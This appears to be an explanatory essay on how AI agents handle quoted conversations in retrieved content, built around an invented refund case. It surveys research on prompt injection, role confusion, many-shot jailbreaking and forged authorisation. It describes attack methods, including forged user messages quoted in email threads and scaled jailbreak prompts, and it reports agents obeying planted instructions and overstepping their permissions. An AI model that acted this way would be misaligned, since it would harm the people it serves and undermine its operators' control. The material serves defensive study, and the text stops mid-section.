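# How an AI agent should treat quoted conversations found in retrieved content

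## What an agent sees when it reads someone else's conversation

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. It can search a mailbox, open a web page or issue a refund. Much of what the tools return is conversation, such as support tickets, email threads, forum pages, chat exports and logs, and some of the replies in these records come from other AI assistants. These records are quoted conversations, meaning exchanges that the agent reads as content but took no part in.

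Quoted conversations cause trouble because they look so much like the agent's own conversation, with requests, questions and replies in an assistant's voice. An agent can mistake a quoted request for one addressed to it, pick up the quoted assistant's habits, or treat that assistant's decisions as binding. A person who finds an old letter in a file rarely makes these mistakes, but a language model can make them much more easily because of the form in which text reaches it.

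### One string, two sets of speakers

A chat app shows each turn in its own box, but the model receives the conversation as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for running models, explains that every chat model works by continuing such a sequence. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then tune it on conversations, which are still token sequences like any other text.

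The program around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that labels who produced it. The system role holds directions from whoever deployed the agent, the user role holds requests from the person it works for, and the assistant role holds the model's own replies. A chat template, a fixed format that comes with the model, then joins the messages into one text, adding special marker tokens to show where messages begin and end and who is speaking. For most models, the template ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral's template marks the start and end of user messages,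 while Zephyr's labels each message with its speaker.

Tools add a fourth role. A model can't run a tool itself, so it writes a request, and the surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the history under the tool role. In an example in Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a model calls a tool to get the temperature in Paris, and the result is the string "22". A forty-page ticket export enters the history the same way. Some templates put the result very close to the model's own text. In an example for the Gemma 4 models in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the marker that opens the tool's response directly follows the model's tool call, with no marker in between to close the model's turn.

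Only the markers keep these parts distinct. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that the text of a retrieved email and the legitimate instructions pass through the same attention mechanisms, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Yet developers rely on the marked roles to determine which text has the authority to direct the agent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction has an authority level, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain the tool label as marking data from the external world rather than commands.

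When a tool result contains a chat export, the string has two sets of speakers. Marker tokens identify the speakers in the agent's own conversation. The export's speakers are identified only by ordinary text, with labels such as "Customer" and "Assistant", because providers generally neutralise any real marker in the content, for instance by splitting it into several harmless tokens. The template gives every line of the export the tool role, whoever wrote it.

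The inner labels can still affect the model, though. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, before chat models had roles, people got answers out of GPT-3 by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" into plain text. This worked because GPT-3's training data included dialogue in that form. The marker tokens were introduced with ChatGPT in 2022 as a formal version of the same technique. An exported conversation therefore uses the convention that the marker tokens came from.

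### A ticket export and a $50 limit

In this invented case, an online shop runs a support agent. The shop's system message lets the agent refund up to $50 on its own, and larger refunds go to a manager. Until last spring, another company handled the shop's support, and that company's assistant wrote the replies in the old tickets.

A shop employee, who is the user here, asks the agent to summarise one customer's history and then deal with her new complaint about a $180 coffee grinder with a cracked lid. The agent calls a tool and gets the ticket export, in which another company's assistant approves three refunds of $180. Each approval opens with the same cheerful apology, and the assistant never asks for a photograph of the damage. The export also contains the customer's question about whether the guarantee covers wear, and a line telling the assistant to send her next refund to a new card.

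The agent can't do its job if it ignores these conversations. Its summary has to report three refunds of $180, and a manager may well want to know about them before approving a fourth. But the export is limited evidence of what people and assistants said and did. An approval in a transcript shows that an assistant wrote it, but not that the money moved or that the assistant had permission to move it.

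The user may also give the export more weight than that. Suppose the staff member had written "handle this the way we handled her earlier complaints". The agent should then follow past practice, because someone in charge asked it to. That request wouldn't remove the $50 limit, so the agent should prepare a $180 refund and pass it to a manager. Or suppose the staff member had written "do what she asks in her last ticket". The customer's line about the new card would then become part of the user's task, subject to any checks the shop requires. A blanket rule to disregard every request inside a tool result would therefore break ordinary work, because whether the agent should report a request or act on it depends on instructions from outside the export.

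### Four ways to get it wrong

Obeying means carrying out a quoted instruction that nobody in charge of the agent gave. For example, the agent reads the line about the new card and sends a refund to that card. The customer wrote that line to a different assistant about a different order, and the staff member never asked the agent to act on it.

A milder-looking error is to answer a quoted question instead of doing the task. An agent asked for a summary might write two helpful paragraphs on guarantees and wear instead. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for this error with 2,000 items that ask models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle a text containing a problem or a question. When the text was a story summary ending in a question, six models did the assigned task about 5% of the time on average. GPT-4o, asked to rewrite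 such texts, succeeded on none out of a hundred, and most failures were answers to the question. Explicitly telling a model to treat embedded questions as text helped only a little, bringing Llama 3.1 70B to 13% on translation. GPT-4o's accuracy at translating these texts fell from 31% at around 360 tokens to 2% at around 3,000, which suggests that long ticket exports are especially prone to this error. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the test isolates the error cleanly.

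Imitation means copying the manner, format, errors or choices of replies the agent has only read. Although nothing in the export tells it to, the shop's agent opens with the chirpy apology, doesn't ask for a photograph, and settles on $180 because that is what an assistant's reply to this customer looks like.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's own explanation that it copied a choice. *Did the Model Use That?*, a 2026 study of whether models report what influenced them, includes trivia questions accompanied by another AI assistant's answer. When that answer influenced Qwen3-8B, the model credited it only 16% of the time. Asking the shop's agent why it chose $180 would therefore be a weak check for copying.

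The same tendency shows more clearly in live conversation between agents. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, each representing a different side. In some conversations, an agent dropped its role and took up its partner's language or decisions. In one, a customer's agent began talking like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The rate of such lapses ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and nobody had tried to induce them. These rates don't carry over to quoted text, because a live partner addresses the agent directly and an exported conversation doesn't. The definition still applies, since an agent can take on both the wording and the decisions of another party without being told to.

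Precedent means treating an earlier decision as a reason to decide the same way now. Here the agent notices its $50 limit but concludes from the three approvals that refunds of $180 are allowed for this customer. Unlike imitation, this relies on an argument, which can sound reasonable. The argument fails because the other assistant may have had a higher limit, or may have been wrong all three times. Courts follow earlier rulings because their legal system gives those rulings force, but the other company's assistant has no authority to set the shop's policy.

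Someone who sees only the $180 refund can't tell which of these errors caused it, but the errors need different remedies. Deleting the line about the new card would remove the instruction an agent might obey. An agent could still copy or cite the three approvals even after that deletion.

### Mistaking the replies for its own

In a related error, the agent mistakes the quoted replies for its own earlier ones. It might tell the customer that it is happy to refund her "as I did last time".

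This matters because a model relies on its own earlier text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. With that reply in its context, the model repeated the mistake in its next piece of writing. When its earlier replies were removed, it chose suitable books, and the quality score rose from 5 to 9. An agent that mistook the three approvals for its own would be similarly inclined to give a fourth.

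Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which messages are theirs. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, they placed identical texts in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open-weight models who had written them. Seven models recognised the messages in the assistant role as their own. Another six represented those messages differently internally but couldn't use the difference to answer. The remaining twelve neither recognised the messages as their own nor represented them differently.

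The result needs careful interpretation because models that failed mostly disowned their own messages rather than claiming a stranger's, and the experiment didn't involve text quoted inside a tool result. A follow-up finding is more worrying. Li and colleagues edited the internal representation of a user message to resemble that of an assistant message, and in all seven set-ups they edited, the model became more likely to claim the user's message. Models seem to recognize their own messages by an internal mark, and they can claim text that isn't theirs if the mark is wrong.

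Users have also reported mix-ups in the other direction. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Anthropic's Claude mistook its own words for the user's. In one, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress and then treated the question as the user's approval. Dwyer first blamed the program around the model for mislabelling messages, but readers then described similar errors in other products, often in very long conversations. The cause has not been established. Ye and colleagues classify this pattern as role confusion, in which a model internally represents text as coming from a different role than the one on its label.

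### With and without an attacker

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the model will read. Hofer and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the direct form, the attacker types into the user's side of the conversation to override the system message. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the instructions in a web page, email or document for an agent to fetch. In one of their tests, a user asked who else was coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contained text made to look like an administrator's order to abandon the lookup and send an email, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, followed it. Their best automated method for writing such text succeeded in 45% of attempts against that model and about 5% against GPT-5, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

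David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by building queries so that the database never treats input as an instruction. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way; it only predicts the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into using its privileges, and doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

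In the invented case, the customer wrote her line about the new card in good faith, to another assistant, about another order. If she had written it hoping that some later agent would obey it, that would be prompt injection. Her intention differs between the two cases, but the agent reads the same text in both and makes the same mistake if it obeys.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested this good-faith version. They took ordinary jobs such as translating or extracting information, and hid three instruction-like remarks in each text, the kind of leftover that turns up in emails, chat records and annotated drafts: a note about output format, say, or a colleague's preference on style. A model passed only if it did the job and ignored all three. No model they tried was fully robust, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro included. Within the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step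 reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. (A few of the planted remarks were hardly innocent, such as one telling the model to ignore everything above, but most were everyday clutter.)

Larger models are usually better at following instructions, and Su and colleagues think this causes the problem because a more capable model finds structure in messy text and treats a stray remark as a requirement. As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a distracted answer had 2.24 times the perplexity of a correct one. At 32 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.30. However, the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, so the bigger models may have predicted them better only because the style was familiar. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help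 either. It lowered scores in Qwen3's dense models up to about 32 billion parameters and raised them in its mixture-of-experts models. Dense models use all their parameters for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only some.

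## What published rules say about quoted text

A test can mark a model wrong for following a stray remark only if someone has decided whose instructions the model should follow. For a deployed agent, the company that trained the model has to decide this. OpenAI (2025) has done so most explicitly in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

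The rule on quoted text has been in OpenAI's Model Spec since the first version, released in 2024. Mowshowitz quoted it with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI has since revised the hierarchy around it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. A September 2025 update put the Spec's fixed rules on their own level, above everything in a conversation, and an October 2025 update let tool results carry implicit authority in some cases. The notes list no change to the hierarchy in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. The latest version is dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, meant to help models use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the October 2025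 wording is still a fair guide to it.

### Who can direct the agent

The October 2025 version ranks every instruction by where it comes from. When two conflict, the higher one wins.

| Level | Source of the instruction | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed sections of the Model Spec | Rules that neither shop nor employee can lift |
| System | OpenAI's system messages and some Spec sections | Nothing specific |
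| Developer | The company that built the application | The shop's $50 limit |
| User | The person using the application | The employee's request |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | The agent's usual tone |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool messages, quoted text, images, files | The ticket export |

The labels differ slightly from common usage because OpenAI reserves the system role for itself. The shop's message setting its $50 limit is therefore a developer message here.

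To work out which instructions apply, the model first collects candidates from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any candidate that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of one with higher authority, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It takes no candidates from quoted text or tool results unless an applicable instruction gives them authority. The customer's line about a new card is therefore not a candidate, and the model never weighs it against the shop's instructions.

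In describing this procedure, OpenAI writes that the model should ignore such content. Elsewhere, the Spec more carefully treats any instructions in the content as information. Only the second wording works for the shop, because an agent that ignored the export couldn't summarise it.

One of the Spec's examples shows the difference between obeying quoted text and using it as evidence. A developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. The right answer is that it is spam. The model doesn't have to obey the note or ignore it. The note is quite good evidence of spam, because a comment written to influence a spam filter is more likely to be spam.

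Only text with authority can direct what the agent does. Evidence can change what the agent believes, but the agent still acts on that belief under the instructions it already has. The three old approvals are only evidence, so the shop's limit still determines what this agent may do.

### Lending authority to a document

An instruction with authority can give some of that authority to quoted text. In another of the Spec's examples, a developer runs a customer service assistant and forbids it to give free shipping. The developer also pastes in a customer's communication preferences, in quotation marks, and tells the assistant to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect substance. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discount the customer wants. In the correct reply, the assistant refuses free shipping and ends with the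 thank-you line. OpenAI counts both granting free shipping and refusing it without the thank-you line as violations.

Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, although the file arrives as a tool result. The Spec says the model should follow clearly intended, low-risk instructions and ignore those unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. It should also consider who controls the source. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A ticket export is hard to judge by this standard, because the shop keeps the file but customers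 and another company's assistant wrote most of it.

Models can treat a limited delegation as broader than it is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 100 office scenarios in which an agent could carry out certain internal tasks for a colleague. The colleague's email thread contained one such task and a request to write to an outside contact, which the agent's principal had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the principal added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The threads were genuine, but the models treated permission for one request as covering the other, much as an agent might take an employee's "deal with her complaint" to cover the new card. A developer who delegates should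 therefore also state the limit, as the one in the Acme example did.

### When the source is unclear

People often paste text without quotation marks. In the Spec's example, a user asks for help with an email about productivity tips and pastes an article whose postscript asks the assistant to search the user's mailbox for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. Read literally, the postscript is part of the user's message and has the user's authority. OpenAI asks the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as quoted, and check with the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

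The same caution applies even to a source the user chose. Suppose a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The agent should point out that instruction and ask the user to confirm it.

Both examples are easy because hardly anyone wants their social security number sent to a stranger. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have overdetermined answers. A harder test would be a wiki page on which someone had changed a refund limit from $50 to $200, because nothing on the page would look suspicious.

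### The agent's own earlier messages

Assistant messages share the lowest rank with tool results. OpenAI adds that lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. Without this rule, an agent that misread its limit once would have a reason to repeat the mistake. Developers can also submit assistant messages that the model never wrote, so the assistant label doesn't prove authorship. Even if the shop's agent mistook the three approvals for its own, the $50 limit would still apply.

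The Spec also says the model should read instructions in light of their context, including the user's history, and the two demands can conflict. Suppose the shop's message is unclear about whether the $50 limit applies to each item or each order, and the old tickets show two $45 refunds on a single order. An agent that uses these refunds to infer what the shop meant is considering context, but it is also letting lower-level content shape its reading of a higher-level instruction.

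Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection in the 2026 version on using past conversations, memories and similar context to work out what people intend and prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, also mentions context from tools. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use such context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. The cautious way to combine this with the older rule is to use the tickets as evidence of what the employee's request means, and to ask the shop what its limit means.

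### The refund under three sets of instructions

The employee asks the agent for a summary and to deal with the new complaint, but gives no instruction about past tickets. The agent follows that request and the shop's limit, and the export adds no further instructions. The agent reports the three earlier refunds, mentions the line about the new card without acting on it, and passes the $180 request to a manager.

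The user, an employee, wrote "Handle this as we did before" in unquoted text, so the instruction can give the old tickets authority. It can't give them more authority than the employee has, which is why the $180 refund still needs a manager. If the grinder had cost $40, the agent could have followed past practice and paid. It is less clear what "as before" covers. It probably covers the decision to refund, and it may or may not cover the missing photograph. It is unlikely to cover the customer's request about her card, since the shop had never done that. The agent can ask, or it can do the safe part and state its assumption.

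**An export that contradicts the shop's policy.** Suppose the shop's message requires a photograph of any damage, but in the export the old assistant tells the customer that she will never need to send one. The shop's message outranks the export, so the agent asks for the photograph. It should also tell the employee about the promise, because the customer may have relied on it and thrown the lid away. A person should decide whether the shop honours the promise.

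OpenAI's models won't always reach these answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it can't cover every situation. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap with 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures are weak evidence of how a model would handle a forty-page export, because the conversations were simple and everyday and did not yet cover agents or adversarial prompts.

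### Imitation and precedent

The rule on quoted text covers instructions, but an agent can copy a reply that contains none. If the shop's agent copies the old assistant's cheerful apology, it hasn't followed an instruction. The ranking gives little protection because most style defaults sit at the guideline level, where contextual cues can override them without an explicit request. The agent might treat forty pages of cheerful apologies as such a cue. The shop's limit would rule out copying the $180 figure, but not a $45 refund that the customer didn't deserve.

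The passage on autonomy in OpenAI's Spec also applies to precedent. It requires an agent to keep within a scope agreed with the user or developer, including limits such as how much it may spend. Only an explicit update approved by the original user or developer can widen that scope. Old approvals are not such an update, so the agent can't treat them as permission. The Spec doesn't rule out using them as evidence of the shop's policy, and there are good reasons to do so.

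Written policies have gaps, and new employees fill them by looking at how colleagues handled similar cases. Customers can fairly expect similar treatment for similar complaints. An agent can also learn where its permission ends from a record of real dealings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models a limited task, such as handling one kind of request from a named sender, and then had that sender ask for something outside it. With no earlier dealings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests from the same sender, the rates were 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. However, that history was the agent's own, and every request in it was legitimate. An agent can't assume either of these things about a conversation exported from another company's assistant.

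Permission is different, because a ticket rarely records what made a decision legitimate, such as a manager's agreement by telephone. Mistakes also accumulate. If the shop's agent copies a wrong approval, the next agent to read the file finds four approvals instead of three, and the practice looks better established. Anyone who can write to the file can start such a series on purpose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test emails include a false claim of this kind, in which an auditor writes that other teams' email assistants have already sent their confirmations and asks for this department's too.

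OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle the cases it didn't foresee. By case law, OpenAI means explicit, published rulings that people can debate and revise. Old ticket replies have none of those features, so the comparison doesn't support treating them as precedent. An agent should let past practice guide choices it already has the authority to make. If past practice suggests going beyond that authority, the agent has a reason to ask someone.

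### Can any such rule be enough?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that keeping instructions apart from data misses a growing share of attacks. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement is dangerous because it may be false, even though it isn't an instruction. An agent that disregards all such statements will also disregard true ones and fail at its job. They propose judging each action by its context instead, including who is asking, on what authority, and whose interests are at stake. They borrow this framework from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting.

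A small theorem supports the argument. Suppose the export contains a note that a manager has approved the $180 refund, and the agent can't check it. The note may be genuine or forged, but the agent sees the same text either way, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. The probabilities of its two possible mistakes then add up to one:

$$P(\text{pay} \mid \text{forged}) + P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{genuine}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

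An agent will accept at least half of fake approvals, reject at least half of genuine ones, or both. It can become harder to fool only by rejecting more genuine approvals.

In their experiments, false claims of authorisation were hard for filters to detect but changed one model's behaviour only slightly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to reply, and the other said only that a reply would be welcome. Two prompt injection filters could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it, so it often overstepped even without the claim.

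When an attacking model rewrote the emails over up to 15 rounds, in three separate attempts per scenario, it got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. Claude then treated the forged message as the user's own instruction.

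The Model Spec addresses that trick by giving a message quoted inside an email no authority by default, even if the user wrote it. An agent that followed this rule would sometimes miss a genuine instruction, but this would do little harm because the user can repeat it directly. The agent in the experiment had looser rules. Its system message allowed it to send emails based on common norms and trusted policies, and told it not to ask the user first. The 96.7% figure therefore shows how easily a model loses track of who said what, but it is weaker evidence against the Spec's rule.

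The travel refund is a harder case for the Spec. If the shop's instructions allow large refunds once a manager has approved them, a forged approval note can work without any authority, as long as the agent believes it. The agent could then follow the Spec's ranking and still pay the forger, because the ranking covers whose instructions to follow but not which facts to accept.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian largely supply the best reply themselves. The theorem applies only when the agent can't tell the two cases apart, and they don't claim that this happens in every deployment. An agent can tell a genuine note from a forged one by looking up the approval in the manager's own system or asking the manager. If it can't check, it should lean heavily towards not paying, because a delayed refund annoys a customer, while money sent to a forger may be gone for good.

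Checking has drawbacks, and these grow as agents work with less supervision. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmation requests can train users to approve everything automatically. The shop mostly avoids this problem because a manager already has to see every refund above $50. The agent can attach the note to its request, and the manager will know whether the note is real.

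## Experiments on whether models copy the replies they read

The old assistant's replies in the ticket export could affect the agent without convincing it of anything, whereas a forged approval works only if the agent believes it. This is because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. Most experiments on this tendency used material other than quoted conversations, such as invented dialogues, records the agent had stored itself, or the model's own replies in a chat. Each of these differs from an email thread or chat export in ways that limit how well the results apply.

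### Why a model continues a pattern

Much of the text that a language model learns to predict follows patterns. If ten lines of a glossary each pair an English word with its French translation, the eleventh almost certainly does the same. A model that picks up the pattern from the page predicts better than one that relies only on what it has memorised, so training favours this ability. It is called in-context learning, and it lets a model adopt a behaviour from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trace its first demonstration to GPT-3 and note that it improves summarising, arithmetic and reasoning.

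A model can treat replies in its prompt as examples to copy even if nobody presents them that way. A developer who wants a certain style of answer may deliberately put a few questions and sample answers into the prompt. A ticket export has the same structure, with a complaint followed by a reply, over and over. Nothing in the text marks the developer's pairs as examples to follow or the export's pairs as a record of past conversations.

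Chat training may make models more likely to copy assistant replies than other text. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that text in the assistant role usually shows the model behaving as its developers want, while text in the user and tool roles can contain anything, including errors and rude words. A model could therefore learn to treat earlier assistant replies as good examples of what to write next. This effect should be weaker for the quoted assistant's replies because they sit inside a tool result, but they still look like assistant replies.

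*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues, who found that a model becomes more likely to write a sentence each time that sentence recurs in its context. A model that reads the shop's export may well copy the cheerful apology that opens every old reply.

### Hundreds of invented replies

The most detailed measurements come from research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do things its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without safety training to write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They shuffled the exchanges, joined them into one long prompt formatted as an ordinary chat, and put a new harmful request at the end. The prompt showed the assistant complying every time but contained no argument for doing so.

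Their main target was Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for four kinds of request.

| Invented exchanges | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The number of examples needed depends on how strongly the model was trained against the behaviour, so an export with three approvals might still influence an agent even though four examples did almost nothing in that test. In another test, about eight exchanges in which an assistant insulted people who had asked harmless questions were enough to make Claude 2.0 do the same more than half the time. Safety training doesn't discourage a chirpy apology or a forgotten request for a photograph, so an agent could plausibly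 copy these from even fewer examples.

The effect grew in a regular way. If *n* is the number of exchanges, Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value on the left side of the equation means a harmful reply is more likely. *C* sets how unlikely that reply is at the start, α sets how fast the examples change its likelihood, and *K* is a floor that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

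To illustrate the law with invented values, suppose *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one exchange, the left side is 4, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁴, or about 2%. With 16 exchanges it is 1, or 37%, and with 64 it is 0.5, or 61%. The left side halves each time the number of exchanges quadruples.

If developers train the model to resist and the training doubles *C* to 8, the attacker needs 64 exchanges instead of 16 to reach 37%, so the training only delays the attack. If the training instead lowers α to 0.1 and leaves *C* at 4, 64 exchanges get the attacker only to about 7%. A lasting defence has to reduce α or raise *K*.

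Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and training on examples of the attack with up to ten exchanges both raised *C* but left α about the same. They also tested text added to the prompt. A few refusals placed before an attack with 205 exchanges lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. They didn't measure how much such warnings would impair normal use, where developers often want the model to learn from examples.

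The same kind of power law appeared when they tested the model that Claude 2.0 was built from on ordinary question-answering tasks, which suggests that the attack relies on general in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples. Anil and colleagues also offer a toy model of why a power law might arise. Suppose that one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, averages what it reads from each of the *n* examples:

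$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the information from example *i*. The average differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. These differences point in all directions, so their effects on the success rate cancel to first order. The remaining effect shrinks as 1/*n*, so the success rate approaches its limit along a power law with exponent −1. The paper leaves open whether real models work this way.

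### Do the speaker labels matter?

A ticket export labels its speakers in plain text, so it matters whether the effect depends on the model's usual labels. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes had little effect on α, and if anything made the attacks more effective. When they renamed the speakers "banana" and "orange", within the first few exchanges the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the user and assistant labels. A model may therefore follow examples just as readily when an export labels the speakers "Customer" and "Support".

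Ackerman and Panickssery tested a setup closer to a quoted chat on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They put an invented conversation of up to 48 exchanges inside a single user message, with made-up speaker labels. These labels stopped the attack without retraining on three of the four test sets. On the set with insults, however, the slope that measures learning from the examples was −0.013 with both the real and the made-up labels. Labels seem to matter less for bad manners than for dangerous content, and manners are what an agent is most likely to pick up from old tickets.

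They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper reply. This nearly eliminated successful attacks and, contrary to the 2024 results, flattened the slope. It removed the slope on the insults, but on one set of harmful questions a slope of −0.013 remained under made-up labels. The model could still learn from harmless examples. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and at most 48 exchanges, so they don't show what happens with hundreds.

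*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed example of a safe reply at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success on both open and commercial models. Anil and colleagues found that refusals at the start helped little, so position may matter, though the two teams tested different models.

All of these attacks end with an unanswered request inside the invented conversation, which the model is meant to answer. The shop's agent instead gets the employee's request in a separate message, and the export arrives as a tool result to summarise. This probably makes the agent less likely to copy the replies in the export. An attacker who plants an invented dialogue in a tool result adds the problem of forgery, but a genuine ticket file can also contain the repeated replies that encourage copying.

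### From narrow examples to wider behaviour

An agent that copies careless approvals might also become careless about other things, such as checking addresses. Anil and colleagues tested a version of this by asking for deceptive content after showing the model examples on other topics. The attack failed when every example was about discrimination. It worked about as well as with examples of deception when the examples came from all the other categories. For requests on some other topics, the attack was weaker without matching examples, but it still grew stronger as the number of examples increased.

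Based on that evidence, reading three similar refund approvals shouldn't change much about a model's behavior beyond how it handles refunds. A long export in which the old assistant skips photographs, waives delivery fees and gives out addresses is a greater risk, because the examples have only carelessness in common, and the model may carry that into other tasks.

Fine-tuning can produce much stranger shifts. Training a model on bad code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training it on a few harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure can make it adopt that person's values. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar shifts from putting the facts in the prompt instead of training on them. This didn't work with three of the datasets from the original fine-tuning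 research, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Examples in a prompt can therefore change a model's wider persona, but less reliably than training does. These examples were short questions and answers, so the result gives only modest reason to worry about chat exports.

Live conversation can also shift a model's wider behaviour. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games with other models, and the shift was larger when the opponents were malicious. Repeating the system prompt often made things worse. The agents were taking part in the conversation, as in the hotel negotiations described earlier, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how much reading an old conversation would affect a model. But the system prompt result suggests that a shop may not be able to cancel out forty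 pages of bad examples by restating its policy.

### Records an agent retrieves from its memory

Many agents keep a memory of past tasks. When a new task arrives, the surrounding program finds similar old ones and adds them to the prompt with the agent's answers. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, usually running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network.

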